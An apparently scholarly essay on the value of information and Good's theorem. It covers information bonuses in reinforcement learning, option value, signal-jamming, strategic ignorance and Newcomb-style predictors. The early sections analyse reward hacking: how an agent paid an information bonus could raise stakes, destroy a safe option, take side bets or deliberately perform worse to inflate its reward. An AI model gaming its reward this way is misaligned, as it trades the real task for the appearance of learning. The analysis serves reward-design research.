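One general way to raise the bonus is to raise the stakes. Multiplying all the payoffs by a number k greater than 1 multiplies the value of every signal by k, and adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change it. In De Lara's terms, the agent has added k − 1 copies of the same problem. Suppose someone offers to multiply the payoffs in the running example by ten for a fee of 95. An agent that will learn the state would get 100 − 95 = 5 instead of 10, so it should refuse. But learning the state becomes worth 10 instead of 1, so payoff plus bonus rises from 11 to 15, and an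 agent with the bonus accepts.

Losing money can have a similar effect. Whitmeyer considers people with constant absolute risk aversion, who find a given gamble equally attractive however rich they are. In the usual formula, their utilities are all negative, and losing a given amount of money multiplies them all by the same number above 1. This makes every outcome worse but widens the gaps between outcomes, so information adds more utility. If such a person also received a bonus equal to that added utility, throwing money away would raise their total utility, including the bonus, whenever the information more than halved the absolute value of their expected utility.

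An agent can also make information more valuable by worsening its default, as destroying Safe does. It may not need to change its surroundings to do this. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that estimates how much asking a particular question would improve on the result the assistant would achieve by continuing alone. This estimate depends on how well the assistant uses the answer, whereas the standard value of information assumes that the assistant uses it optimally. *CLEAT* uses the estimate to decide whether to ask. If a designer instead rewarded the assistant according to this estimate, the assistant could increase its reward by doing worse on its own.

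Side bets are the most general method, because they can make any noise worth observing. Suppose the agent tosses a coin, covers it, and gives 10 to a machine that returns the money only if the agent names the face correctly. Without looking, the agent expects to lose 5. If it looks, it gets its money back, so looking is worth 5 even though the agent ends up with no more than it started with. The agent can earn no more from each bet than the value of perfect information, but it can keep repeating the bet with new tosses, so its total has no limit.

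An agent that can choose its own bets can make its payoffs depend on the die from the earlier example, or on static. By De Lara's theorem, adding such a bet leaves the value of information in the agent's other problems intact, as long as the bet doesn't interfere with them.

### Why an agent without the bonus declines

An agent that earns only its payoffs judges a new problem by the best payoff it can expect, given what it will know when it chooses. The best it can get from the machine is its own 10 back, so it gains nothing by playing, and if tossing the coin takes any effort, it has a reason not to. The value of looking is high only because the agent would lose so much by choosing without looking, and it can avoid that loss by not playing.

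The agent will accept some bets on coins. If a stranger charges 6 to play and pays 10 for correctly naming the face, an agent that can look first expects to make 4, so it should play as often as the stranger allows, and may toss the coin itself. If it can't look, it expects to lose 1 and declines. In both cases it decides by its expected profit, not by the value of looking, which is 5 in this game and in the machine's.

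The same agent never expects to gain by removing one of its own options if the other payoffs stay the same and nobody else reacts, because it can leave the option unused. But somebody else may gain by removing it. Whitmeyer discusses an earlier result by Szalay about an employer whose interests match an employee's, except that only the employee bears the effort of gathering information. In the running example, suppose that learning the state takes effort that lowers the employee's payoff by 2. With Safe available, learning is worth only 1, so the employee doesn't learn the state and the employer gets 9. Without Safe, learning is worth 5, so the employee learns the state and the employer gets 10.

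The employer is better off by 1, but the employee, who also paid the 2, ends up with 8 instead of 9. So destroying Safe can make sense for someone who benefits from the information without paying for it. A designer who pays an agent for the value of information deliberately creates a similar gap between the agent's reward and the full result.

### A floor instead of a bonus

Learning agents still need some way to discover that looking is worthwhile. For example, a robot replacing a circuit board in an unfamiliar appliance has to look at where the cables go before unplugging them, because several of the connectors are identical. The benefit comes hundreds of steps later, when the robot plugs them back in, and by then it may have no way to tell which of thousands of earlier actions helped.

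One solution is to use the bonus only when choosing what to try. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimate of each action's value and tries the action with the highest total. The bonus isn't part of the reward, so it doesn't have to raise the agent's estimate of how much reward the action will bring. The bonus can still lead the agent to try useless actions.

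The robot example comes from Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, who propose using the value of information as a lower bound. They would estimate it from recordings of the agent's past behaviour. Hiding one observation from a recorded history shows how much worse the agent's later choice would have been without it. For an action that leads to an observation, they proved that

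value of the action ≥ L + γᵏ b

Here b is the value of the observation for a decision k steps later, and γ is again the discount factor. L is the expected reward on the way to that decision, plus the discounted value of making it without what the agent learned from the action. The agent would then learn from the larger of two numbers:

target = max(usual target, L + γᵏ b)

The usual target is the reward for the next step plus the estimated value of what follows. The bound raises this target if it is too low because the agent hasn't yet connected looking with the later benefit, and leaves it unchanged if it is already correct.

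In the running example, with no discounting and no other rewards, L is 9 and learning the state adds 1, so the bound is 10. Destroying Safe changes the sum to 5 + 5, which is still 10. With the 80% signal, the bound is 9 + 0 = 9 if the agent keeps Safe and 5 + 3 = 8 if it destroys Safe, so the agent has no reason to destroy it. Strauss and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that adds credit for predicted later reward to the reward itself, which they say could count the same reward twice.

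The bound also handles observations that are useful only together. The encrypted message and the coin toss that decodes it were each worth nothing alone, but worth 1 together. If the agent always goes on to see both, the proposed method credits each with 1. Adding these credits to the reward as bonuses would give the agent 2 for information worth 1. Using them as bounds avoids this double counting, because each bound applies to the value of a different action and neither adds any reward.

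All this assumes that the agent knows the exact values. In practice it would have to estimate them, and Strauss and colleagues warn that taking the maximum of noisy estimates favours the ones that are too high. Suppose the usual target is correctly 10, and the estimated bound is 12 half the time and 8 the other half. The estimated bound is right on average, but the larger of the target and the bound is 12 half the time and 10 otherwise, which averages 11. Calculating b also takes a maximum over which later observations to leave out, which can push the bound up further.

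They chose this bound over a simpler one partly for this reason. The simpler bound is at least as tight when the values are exact, but it includes the value of everything the agent happens to see later, which might make it noisier. They are still guessing that their version is less noisy, since they haven't yet implemented the estimator or the bound. Their only experiment tested a way of retrieving memories, using an ordinary learning algorithm.

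Estimation errors can also mislead agents that use the value of information only to decide where to look. Suppose an agent estimates the value of watching each of a hundred screens of static, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of about 0.1. All the true values are zero, but the highest estimate will typically be about 0.25, so the agent may watch that screen. Unlike an agent with a bonus, it gains nothing from the mistake, and better estimates would stop it from watching.

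## When randomness is worth making

An agent that earned only its payoffs had no use for the coin machine, but the proof that noise is worthless assumes that the noise affects no payoff (P3). An agent can often make a payoff depend on noise, and it may then want to create disorder even though it doesn't value surprise itself.

Suppose a project and its alternative each pay 5 for certain. The agent can make the project's payoff depend on a coin flip, so that it pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails, which still averages 5. An agent that sees the result before choosing takes the project on heads and the alternative on tails, and expects (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5. An agent that has to choose before the flip still expects 5, so it gains nothing from the coin.

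### Spreading out a payoff

Let x be what the project turns out to pay and k what the alternative pays. An agent that sees x first gets the larger of the two, max(x, k). Like V, this is convex, so by Jensen's inequality

E[max(x, k)] ≥ max(E[x], k)

The right-hand side is the agent's expected payoff if it chooses without looking, or if the project is certain to yield its average. So an agent that can look first never lowers its expected payoff by spreading out the project's payoff around the same average.

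The spread has to be wide enough to change the agent's choice. If the project pays m + d or m − d at even odds, the agent gains

(d − |m − k|)/2

when d is larger than the gap between m and k, and nothing otherwise. In the example, m, k and d are all 5, so the gain is 2.5. If the alternative paid 10, the same spread would be worthless, because the project could never beat it.

The agent would pay a fee of up to 2.5 for the spread. It would accept a larger fall in the project's own average, because it takes the project only when the project turns out well. If the project pays 6 or −4, its average drops from 5 to 1, yet the agent expects (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5. When the two outcomes are 10 apart, the agent prefers the spread as long as the project's average is above zero.

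But for anyone who has already committed to the project, the expected payoff falls from 5 to 1 so that the agent's can rise by 0.5. The extra 0.5 is real payoff, so the agent hasn't exploited a fault in its reward, but it has no reason to count what other people lose.

None of this conflicts with Good's theorem, which doesn't rank one decision problem against another. Once the project depends on the coin, the coin is no longer noise, and seeing it is worth 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. If p is the chance of heads, the best expected payoff has changed from 5 to max(10p, 5). The difference between the two payoffs is convex in p, so by Whitmeyer's test every signal about the coin is worth at least as much as before. In effect, the agent has added a bet that, unlike the machine's, makes a profit, because it wins 5 on heads and loses 5 on tails, and the agent can decline it after seeing the coin.

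### Options and flexibility

The same rule applies to financial options. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a set price, called the strike price, and it pays max(x − strike, 0) if the asset turns out to be worth x. The agent in the example holds a sure 5 plus a call option on the project with a strike price of 5. Merton (1973) showed in *Theory of Rational Option Pricing* that such an option never loses value when the asset becomes riskier.

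Rasmusen (2007), in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?*, gives a short proof. Suppose some probability moves from a middle value of the asset to a lower and a higher value, keeping the average the same. If the strike price is below all three values, the owner always buys, so the changes cancel. If it is above all three, the owner never buys, so the change has no effect. If it lies between the lowest and the highest, the owner benefits from the higher value and can ignore the lower one, so the option's value rises.

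Extra variance isn't enough to make an option more valuable, though. In one of Rasmusen's examples, one asset is worth 7 with probability 80% and 12 otherwise, and a second is worth 10 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise. Both average 8, and the second has four times the variance. But an option to buy at 11 is worth 0.2 on the first asset and nothing on the second, which never rises above 10. The second asset isn't a spread of the first in the required sense.

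*Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities* shows by example that an option on a riskier stock can have a lower market price. Rasmusen explains that the option might pay most when investors are already rich and value the money less. The rule for the project avoids this problem because it measures payoffs in utility, which already accounts for how much the agent values each outcome.

Economists describe the ability to change course as flexibility. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, related its value to how much information an agent expects to receive, and used it to explain why people hold cash or put off investments they can't reverse. In the example, flexibility and information are useful only together:

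| Expected payoff when the project pays 0 or 10 | Looks before choosing | Chooses before looking |
|---|---|---|
| Can take the alternative | 7.5 | 5 |
| Must take the project | 5 | 5 |

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) applies this to a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot first, or wait. If the quality of future systems becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, waiting and piloting become at least as valuable as before, because the firm can still decline to install anything. The value of installing now doesn't change, because that payoff is linear in future quality and so depends only on the average. The firm doesn't create this uncertainty, but if it was waiting, it would have some reason to welcome it.

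### Gambling when others bear the losses

An agent doesn't need to look first if it can walk away from a bad result afterwards, because its payoff is then convex in the same way. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, proved that a fallback of this kind always makes people less risk-averse in their choices, however risk-averse they really are, and that no other kind of change to a decision problem always does so. Any drop in risk aversion could also be the result of a new fallback, so an observer who sees an agent gambling can't tell from its choices alone whether it likes risk or is protected against losses.

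Bankruptcy gives a firm's owner a fallback at the lenders' expense. Suppose the firm owes its lenders 5. A cautious plan will leave it worth 6, while a gamble will leave it worth 10 or nothing, with equal probability. The lenders get the first 5 and the owner keeps the rest.

| Expected value | Cautious plan | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| To the owner | 1 | 2.5 |
| To the lenders | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

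The owner gains 1.5 by gambling and the lenders lose 2.5, so 1 is lost overall. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, analyse this conflict by treating the owner's share as a call option on the firm, with the debt as the strike price. They compare the situation to playing poker with borrowed money when your own liability is small.

In the example, lenders who foresee the gamble would pay only 2.5 for a promise of 5. The owner would end up with that 2.5 and a share worth 2.5, for a total of 5. If the owner chose the cautious plan and the lenders trusted the owner to do so, the total would be 6. The owner therefore bears the loss of 1 and would pay up to that much for a way to guarantee the cautious plan. Jensen and Meckling doubt that a contract could remove the problem entirely, because its terms would have to cover nearly everything the firm does.

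Lenders can at least bargain over a contract, but many of the people harmed by a financial crisis never agreed to anything. Curello and colleagues mention crises that arose partly because bankers placed risky bets knowing they wouldn't be personally liable for large losses. A banker who gambles this way may still maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and earn no bonus for information. Good's theorem applies to that banker, but it concerns only the banker's own expected payoff, not what the bets do to other people.

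### Being hard to predict

Randomness can also be useful without changing any payoff if someone is trying to predict what the agent will do. In matching pennies, the agent and an opponent each choose heads or tails. The opponent wins 1 from the agent if the choices match, and the agent wins 1 from the opponent if they differ.

Suppose the agent picks heads with probability q. The opponent expects 2q − 1 by picking heads and 1 − 2q by picking tails, so an opponent who knows q can expect

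max(2q − 1, 1 − 2q) = |2q − 1|

and the agent expects to lose that amount. An agent that always picks heads loses 1 every round, and one that picks it 70% of the time loses 0.4 on average. The loss is zero only at q = ½. The same reasoning applies to the opponent, so in equilibrium both toss fair coins, and neither expects to win.

The opponent's expected winnings form the same kind of convex curve as V, and the agent does best by keeping the opponent's belief at the curve's lowest point. This works only while the opponent can't see the coin. If the opponent sees it before choosing, the agent loses 1 every time, as if it had never tossed. An opponent with a signal that is right 80% of the time wins an average of 0.6 per round.

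A fixed choice in a sealed envelope is as safe as a coin flip if the opponent thinks heads and tails equally likely. But the opponent can't predict a coin flip even if they know exactly how the agent thinks.

Against an opponent who doesn't react, randomising is a mistake. If the opponent picks heads 60% of the time, the agent should always pick tails, which has an expected gain of 0.2, while tossing a coin has an expected gain of zero. This fits the earlier result that a random mixture of plans can't beat the best plan in it. That result assumes P4, under which nobody else reacts, and randomising is useful only when P4 fails.

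Good's theorem also applies to the opponent, who gains 1 from seeing the agent's coin. Hiding the coin removes that gain and leaves the agent 1 better off. The agent garbles only the opponent's evidence, not its own. Whether this is harmful depends on who the opponent is. Customs officers can search lorries at random to make smuggling harder, but smugglers can also pick routes at random to avoid being caught.

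### Jamming a rival's signal

A firm can gain by spoiling what a rival learns from the market. *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) describes a new firm that doesn't know how profitable it will be and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. An established firm can interfere with that inference by competing more aggressively, for example by cutting its prices.

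Suppose the market is equally likely to be good or bad for the newcomer. If the newcomer stays for a second year, it will gain 4 in a good market and lose 6 in a bad one. Without evidence, it expects to lose 1 by staying, so it leaves. If it learns the truth, it stays only in a good market, which makes the information worth 2 to it. The established firm earns 10 in the second year if it is alone and 4 if the newcomer stays, so it expects 7 if the newcomer learns the truth and 10 if the newcomer learns nothing. The established firm would therefore pay up to 3 to keep the newcomer ignorant.

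But a predictable price cut may hide nothing. Suppose a newcomer's first-year profit is 6 in a good market and 2 in a bad one, and the established firm's price cut lowers either figure by 4. A newcomer that doesn't suspect the cut earns 2 in a good market, thinks the market is bad, and leaves. One that expects the cut allows for it and correctly concludes that the market is good. The established firm still has a reason to cut, because without the cut the newcomer would also earn 2 in a bad market and would mistake it for a good market with a cut. As long as the cut costs less than 3, the established firm keeps making it, even though the newcomer learns the truth.

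The established firm would do better if it could commit to deciding on the cut by coin toss. A profit of 2 would then put the newcomer's belief at 50%, and it would leave. It would stay only after seeing a profit of 6, which happens one time in four, so the established firm would expect 8.5 in the second year, minus half the cost of a cut. Committing is difficult because once the newcomer believes the firm is tossing a coin, the firm does best by cutting every time.

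In Rasmusen (1997), an established firm knows the size of the market, while its rival sees only profits. The established firm may hide the size by behaving the same way whether the market is large or small, hide it by acting partly at random, or reveal it, depending on how likely a large market is and how much a monopoly is worth. In *Signal-jamming in the Frequency Domain* (Taub, 2023), two firms each try to learn about the other's private demand from a noisy price, and each produces more than it otherwise would to limit what the other can learn.

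As in matching pennies, the established firm gains because its rival knows less. Good's theorem still holds for the newcomer. If it could learn nothing from its profits, it would lose the 2 that the information was worth. Consumers may pay lower prices for a while but could pay more later if the newcomer leaves.

### Raiffa's coin

An agent that won't settle on a probability may still want to flip a coin, even when the flip won't affect any payoff or help it fool an opponent. The standard example comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they bet on red or black. No single probability can justify this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. Economists call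 this preference ambiguity aversion.

In one common model, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by whichever is worst for that bet. If someone thinks the chance of red is anywhere from 30% to 70%, a bet that pays 1 on red is worth 0.3 to them, and so is the same bet on black. A bet on the known urn is worth 0.5.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a coin removes the difference. Saito (2014) sets out the argument in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*. The bettor flips a coin and bets on red in the unknown urn if it lands heads, or on black if it lands tails. Whether the ball is red or black, the bet has a 50% chance of winning, so its value rises from 0.3 to 0.5, although the coin has no connection with the urn.

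An agent that satisfies P5 has a single probability r for red, so a bet on red is worth r and a bet on black is worth 1 − r. Choosing between them with a fair coin is worth ½, the average of the two, which is never more than the larger. The coin therefore has no value, as the theorem implies. An agent that judges by the worst case values each option at its lowest expected value over a set of probabilities. The minimum of several straight lines is concave, whereas the curve in Good's proof is convex, so averaging two bets can be better than either.

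### Whether the coin really helps

Saito raises three objections to Raiffa. One is about how people picture the toss. If you imagine the coin landing first, you see yourself facing a bet on red or a bet on black, each still worth 0.3, and the coin has achieved nothing. Saito's model gives a weight δ to the belief that the coin removes the uncertainty. With these numbers, the coin is worth

0.5δ + 0.3(1 − δ)

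so someone who is evenly divided values it at 0.4. The second objection is that Ellsberg never offered a free choice of colour, without which there is nothing to randomise over. The third is that people may not stick to what the coin tells them.

*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) describes how that third problem could keep an agent tossing a coin for ever. After the coin lands heads, the agent holds a bet worth 0.3, but another toss seems to be worth 0.5, so it tosses again. This is about as close as an agent with no information bonus comes to being stuck in front of the noisy television, and it happens because the agent can't commit to an outcome.

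Theorists have built the timing into their models. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) let nature settle part of the uncertainty before the person acts and the rest afterwards, so a coin may remove only some of the ambiguity. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (Akita and Nakamura, 2025) gives the example of someone who knows little about Athens or Beijing and can bet on warm weather in either city. Tossing a coin to choose the bet before the weather is settled gives no protection and leaves the person with two unfamiliar cities to think about, so they may dislike the coin.

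Kuzmics and colleagues tested Raiffa's argument with two urns, one holding 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other holding green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. A bet on white wins 49% of the time, while tossing a coin to decide between betting on green and yellow wins 50% of the time. Some participants could choose the coin as an explicit option, and somebody else tossed it after the draw. Some also watched two short videos, one explaining Raiffa's argument and the other pointing out that each side of the coin still leads to a bet with unknown odds.

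| Share betting on white | No videos | After both videos |
|---|---|---|
| No coin option | 45% | 58% |
| Coin option | 37% | 23% |

Each group had 54 to 60 people, so neither change across a row is conclusive. The gap between 58% and 23% is much too large to be chance, though Kuzmics and colleagues ran that comparison only after seeing the data. They conclude that many people still find ambiguity aversion reasonable after thinking about it, and choose the hedge when someone else will carry it out.

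Another experiment suggests people can hedge without a coin option. Researchers often ask for several choices and pay for one at random, which acts like Raiffa's coin if the participant thinks about all the choices together. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) asked more than 400 people to choose between a known bag and an unknown one that paid slightly more. About half chose the known bag when they made a single choice. With random payment, only 25–29% showed the same aversion, and it made little difference whether the experimenters rolled the die before or after the draw. A follow-up also varied when the researchers filled the unknown bag. Saito's and Ke and Zhang's models would have predicted some difference there, but random payment still reduced the aversion. Baillon and colleagues found no sign that people making a single choice mentally tossed a coin.

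The hedge can protect an agent from others. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) shows that an employer can profit from a worker's ambiguity aversion by keeping the terms of pay vague, but only if the worker can't randomise. The hedge can also harm anyone who relies on the agent's choice. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 90%. A bet on red might have only a 40% chance of winning, so the agent still prefers to choose the colour by tossing a fair coin, which guarantees a 50% chance. If the money belongs to a client who thinks red is 65% likely, the coin lowers the chance of winning, by the client's own estimate, from 65% to 50%.

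## When an agent gains by staying ignorant

An established firm can gain by keeping its rival ignorant. An agent can also gain by keeping itself ignorant, although Good's theorem seems to rule this out. The theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows (P4) and that the agent will later choose well by its present standards (P5). If either assumption fails, free evidence can have negative value.

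### A seller who would rather not know

Suppose a seller owns an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to them. It is worth 20 more to a buyer, who can't inspect it, and the two split the expected gain from any sale equally.

If the buyer knows that the seller hasn't inspected the asset either, both rely on its average value. That average is 50 for the seller and 70 for the buyer, so the asset sells for 60.

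If the buyer knows that the seller has inspected the asset, they can't agree on a price of 60, because the seller would accept that only for a bad asset. The owner of a good asset would want at least 100. At that price the owner of a bad asset would sell too, so the buyer would refuse to pay 100 for something worth 70 on average. Only a bad asset sells, for 10, and the seller ends up with either 10 or 100, an average of 55.

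A seller who secretly checks the asset's quality does much better. The buyer still offers 60, and the seller sells a bad asset at that price and keeps a good one, for an average payoff of 80.

| What the seller does | Price on offer | Seller's average result | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays ignorant, and the buyer knows it | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Looks, and the buyer knows it | 10 | 55 | 5 |
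| Looks in secret | 60 | 80 | −20 |

If the buyer's offer stays fixed at 60, looking is worth 20 to the seller, as we would expect from Good's theorem. If the buyer then learns that the seller has looked, that costs the seller 25. The harm therefore comes from the buyer knowing that the seller knows. It would also disappear if the seller could prove what the inspection found, because the asset would then sell for 10 or 110, which averages 60, the same as under ignorance.

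At any fixed price between 0 and 100, a secret look at the asset raises the seller's expected result, so the buyer should assume that a seller who can look has done so. A promise not to look doesn't change this, because the seller would gain by secretly breaking it. The seller would pay up to 5 for a way to make looking impossible, such as locking the asset away and giving someone else the key.

The seller has to choose ignorance before inspecting the asset, because forgetting afterwards doesn't work as well. A seller who has found a good asset would rather keep it than forget and sell it for 60. Only a seller with a bad asset wants to wipe the inspection notes and claim ignorance, so a buyer who sees wiped notes should conclude that the asset is bad and offer 10.

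### Insurance and threats

Proof restores the average of 60, but it replaces a certain 60 with a gamble between 10 and 110, so a cautious seller would still prefer that nobody inspected the asset. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) gave an early example of this kind of loss, which economists now call the Hirshleifer effect.

Suppose one farmer has a field on a hill and another has a field in a valley. In a wet year the hill yields 100 and the valley nothing, and in a dry year the reverse happens. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of their harvest. If they agree in advance to share equally, each gets 50 for certain, a utility of about 7.1. If someone publishes a perfect forecast before they agree, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Before the forecast is published, each farmer's expected utility is therefore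 (10 + 0)/2 = 5, the same as they would get from a guaranteed harvest of 25.

Both farmers maximise expected utility and neither knows more than the other, yet free and accurate news has made both worse off, because nobody can insure against an outcome that is already publicly known.

A private forecast, by contrast, helps the farmer who sees it. That farmer can sign only in the bad years, for an expected utility of about 8.5, which leaves the other with about 3.5. So neither farmer gains by refusing to look at the forecast if the other's behavior stays the same, but both gain if they agree to keep it sealed until they have both signed.

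Forecasts also help people prepare. If the unlucky farmer could use the forecast to switch crops and harvest 36, publishing it before they sign would give each an expected utility of 8, which is better than sharing without a forecast. If they signed first and then read the forecast, each would get 68, a higher utility of about 8.2. *The Two Faces of Information* combines these two effects in a model of a whole economy and identifies conditions under which public information is harmful even though it is free and precise.

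Ignorance can also protect someone from threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it, or by giving up a means of communication. Suppose a blackmailer demands 50 and threatens to do 100 in damage otherwise. A target who receives the threat will pay. But a blackmailer who knows that the threat can't get through has no reason to send it, and the target saves 50.

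As in the sale, the benefit depends on what the other party believes. Someone who throws away their phone without the blackmailer knowing may suffer the damage without getting a chance to pay.

### Later selves

An agent may also have to deal with its own future choices. Many people give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, so they make plans they later abandon. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

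Suppose someone will be offered cigarettes at a party tomorrow. Smoking would bring a pleasure of 4 at the party and a later harm of either 6 or 14, equally likely. Today, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so the person gives them equal weight and wants to refuse. At the party, the pleasure will be immediate, and the person will count the later harm at half its size.

If this person stays ignorant, the average harm of 10 will feel like 5 at the party. That is more than the benefit of 4, so they will refuse. If they learn that the harm is only 6, it will feel like 3 and they will smoke, which is a net loss of 2 as they judge it today. If they learn that it is 14, they will refuse anyway. Looking up the answer therefore brings an expected loss of 1, so they should not do it.

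The result depends on the numbers. If the harm were either 0 or 20, the ignorant person would still refuse, but learning that it was 0 would let them enjoy a harmless cigarette, so looking would be worth 2. Ignorance helps only when the news might lead someone to give in to temptation even though doing so is still a bad idea.

*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies a person who can keep sampling free evidence about how harmful a habit is but can't bind their later selves to a decision. The person's successive selves are players in a game. In some equilibria, each self stops learning once its beliefs reach certain values, and every self is better off than in the equilibrium where they learn everything.

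P5 fails here because today's self expects tomorrow's to pick the wrong act. Someone who had already learned that the harm was 6 would even gain 2 by forgetting it, as long as they didn't later guess why the note was missing. (An agent that is unsure of its own goal may have similar reasons not to find out what it is.)

### Conscience

People also avoid information because of how it would make them feel. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the mild example of a crime novel. A reader who enjoys suspense should refuse to learn who the villain is, even though this is relevant to choosing between that novel and a biography. Knowing would spoil the book, so the reader cares about their own beliefs, which P1 excludes.

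Guilt can also lead people to avoid information. *Strategic self-ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58% of people ignored free information about calories, and those at risk then ate significantly more. Unlike Carrillo and Mariotti's smoker, who stays ignorant to resist temptation, these diners seem to have stayed ignorant to give in to it.

The best-known experiment on this concerns harm to other people. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked participants to divide money between themselves and someone else. With full information, a participant could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave them $5. In a second version, participants still saw their own payments, but the other person's were hidden. The hidden payments were either the same as before or swapped, which would make taking $6 better for both people.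 Participants could click a button to find out which, for free.

*Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports the results alongside those of its own replication, in which the other recipient was a children's hospital. The table shows the share of people who took the $6 when that left the recipient with only $1.

| Study | Full information | Payments hidden behind a button |
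|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | 27% | 63% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 17% | 55% |

The replication is much stronger evidence than the original comparison because it included 213 people rather than 35. It also found no connection between using ignorance as an excuse and using other excuses, such as the risk that a donation will do no good.

Suppose the two arrangements are equally likely, and such a person feels as bad about knowingly taking $6 at the other's expense as about losing $2. If informed, they take $6 when it does no harm and $5 otherwise, since $6 with guilt is worth only $4 to them. That averages $5.50. If they never click and feel no guilt, they get the full $6 either way, so staying ignorant is worth 50 cents.

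But suppose guilt grows in proportion to the probability of having done harm. Taking $6 blindly then feels like taking $5, and clicking the button is worth 50 cents. Guilt is just another payoff attached to the outcome, so Good's theorem applies. People who care about harming others therefore gain by avoiding information only if not knowing reduces their guilt by more than the lower probability of harm would.

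Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or to others. Wanting to look fair to oneself breaks P1, and wanting to look fair to others breaks P4. The experiment doesn't separate these two motives, though an observer might well blame someone less for harm they hadn't known about.

Later studies confirm that the behaviour is common. In *Ignorance by choice*, Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined results from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. When participants could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

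However, the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies of the button game, with a combined figure of 45% (Grossman and Hua, 2025, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*). In one study, the share fell sharply when participants had to choose whether to look, and fell further when they saw the information unless they declined it. Some people may therefore stay ignorant simply because they don't bother to click. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because participants readily click when the information wouldn't oblige them to give anything up, and some studies found that people avoided information even when doing so cost them money.

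Grossman and Hua also describe a few people who avoid finding out what they would give up by helping, apparently so that they won't be tempted to stop. They use the same strategy as the smoker, but for someone else's benefit.

### Predictors

An agent may have reason to avoid evidence if someone has already predicted what it will do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. One box visibly contains $1,000. A second, closed box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may take only the closed box or both boxes.

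Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news of choosing it would be, so it favours taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, so it favours taking both boxes, since the money is already in place.

Skyrms adds a free look inside the closed box to Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent that looks will then take both boxes, since that adds $1,000 whatever it saw. Deciding to look is therefore evidence that the closed box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the agent expects $900,000 by taking the closed box without looking and only $101,000 by looking, so it would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed. If it could bind itself to take only the closed box whatever it saw, looking would do no harm.

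A causal agent doesn't mind looking, because it would take both boxes either way. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds generally in causal decision theory. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this with a case in which a predictor fills a black box and a white box before you decide whether to look out of the window for rain. She put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box otherwise. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

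Without looking, you would take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you will become confident that she expected it, and you will take the black box. But by causal reasoning, looking doesn't affect her earlier prediction, so before you look, the black box is worth only 50 cents to you. You should therefore refuse to look.

Looking matters, even though the rain has nothing to do with the money, because you can foresee that looking will change your beliefs in a way you don't now trust. The average of your possible posteriors no longer equals the prior you use to judge the plan, so the proof fails at that step. Ulysses expects a more severe version of this problem from the Sirens.

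In another example, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence. You are then offered a note about where the dollar is, which you think is 90% likely to be right. Choosing without the note gets you the dollar, while following it has an expected value of only 90 cents. The best act here depends on whether you have looked, so the two expected values that are subtracted to give the value of information no longer come from the same decision problem.

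### Evidence that an agent can't read exactly

Beliefs can also shift predictably in the wrong direction when nobody has made any predictions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered here from 0 to 59. At a glance, you can tell where it points only to within one position. If it points to 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

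You can buy a bet that the hand is at an odd number or a bet that it is at an even one. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, you think odd and even are equally likely, so each bet is worth 50 cents to you and you would buy neither. Now suppose you look and the hand is at 53. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so you think an even number is two-thirds likely and buy the bet on even, which loses because 53 is odd. You would buy the losing bet at every other position too. You can therefore expect to lose 60 cents by looking, and should pay anything less than that to avoid it.

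You could correct for this by reasoning that only a hand at 53 would leave exactly those three possibilities, but you would have to know exactly what your evidence is. Ahmed and Salow argue that a glance might not tell you that, though many philosophers would disagree. The example also depends on how precise the glance is. If it leaves you 80% sure of the true position and 10% sure of each neighbour, looking is a good idea. The problem arises only if each neighbour gets more than 25%.

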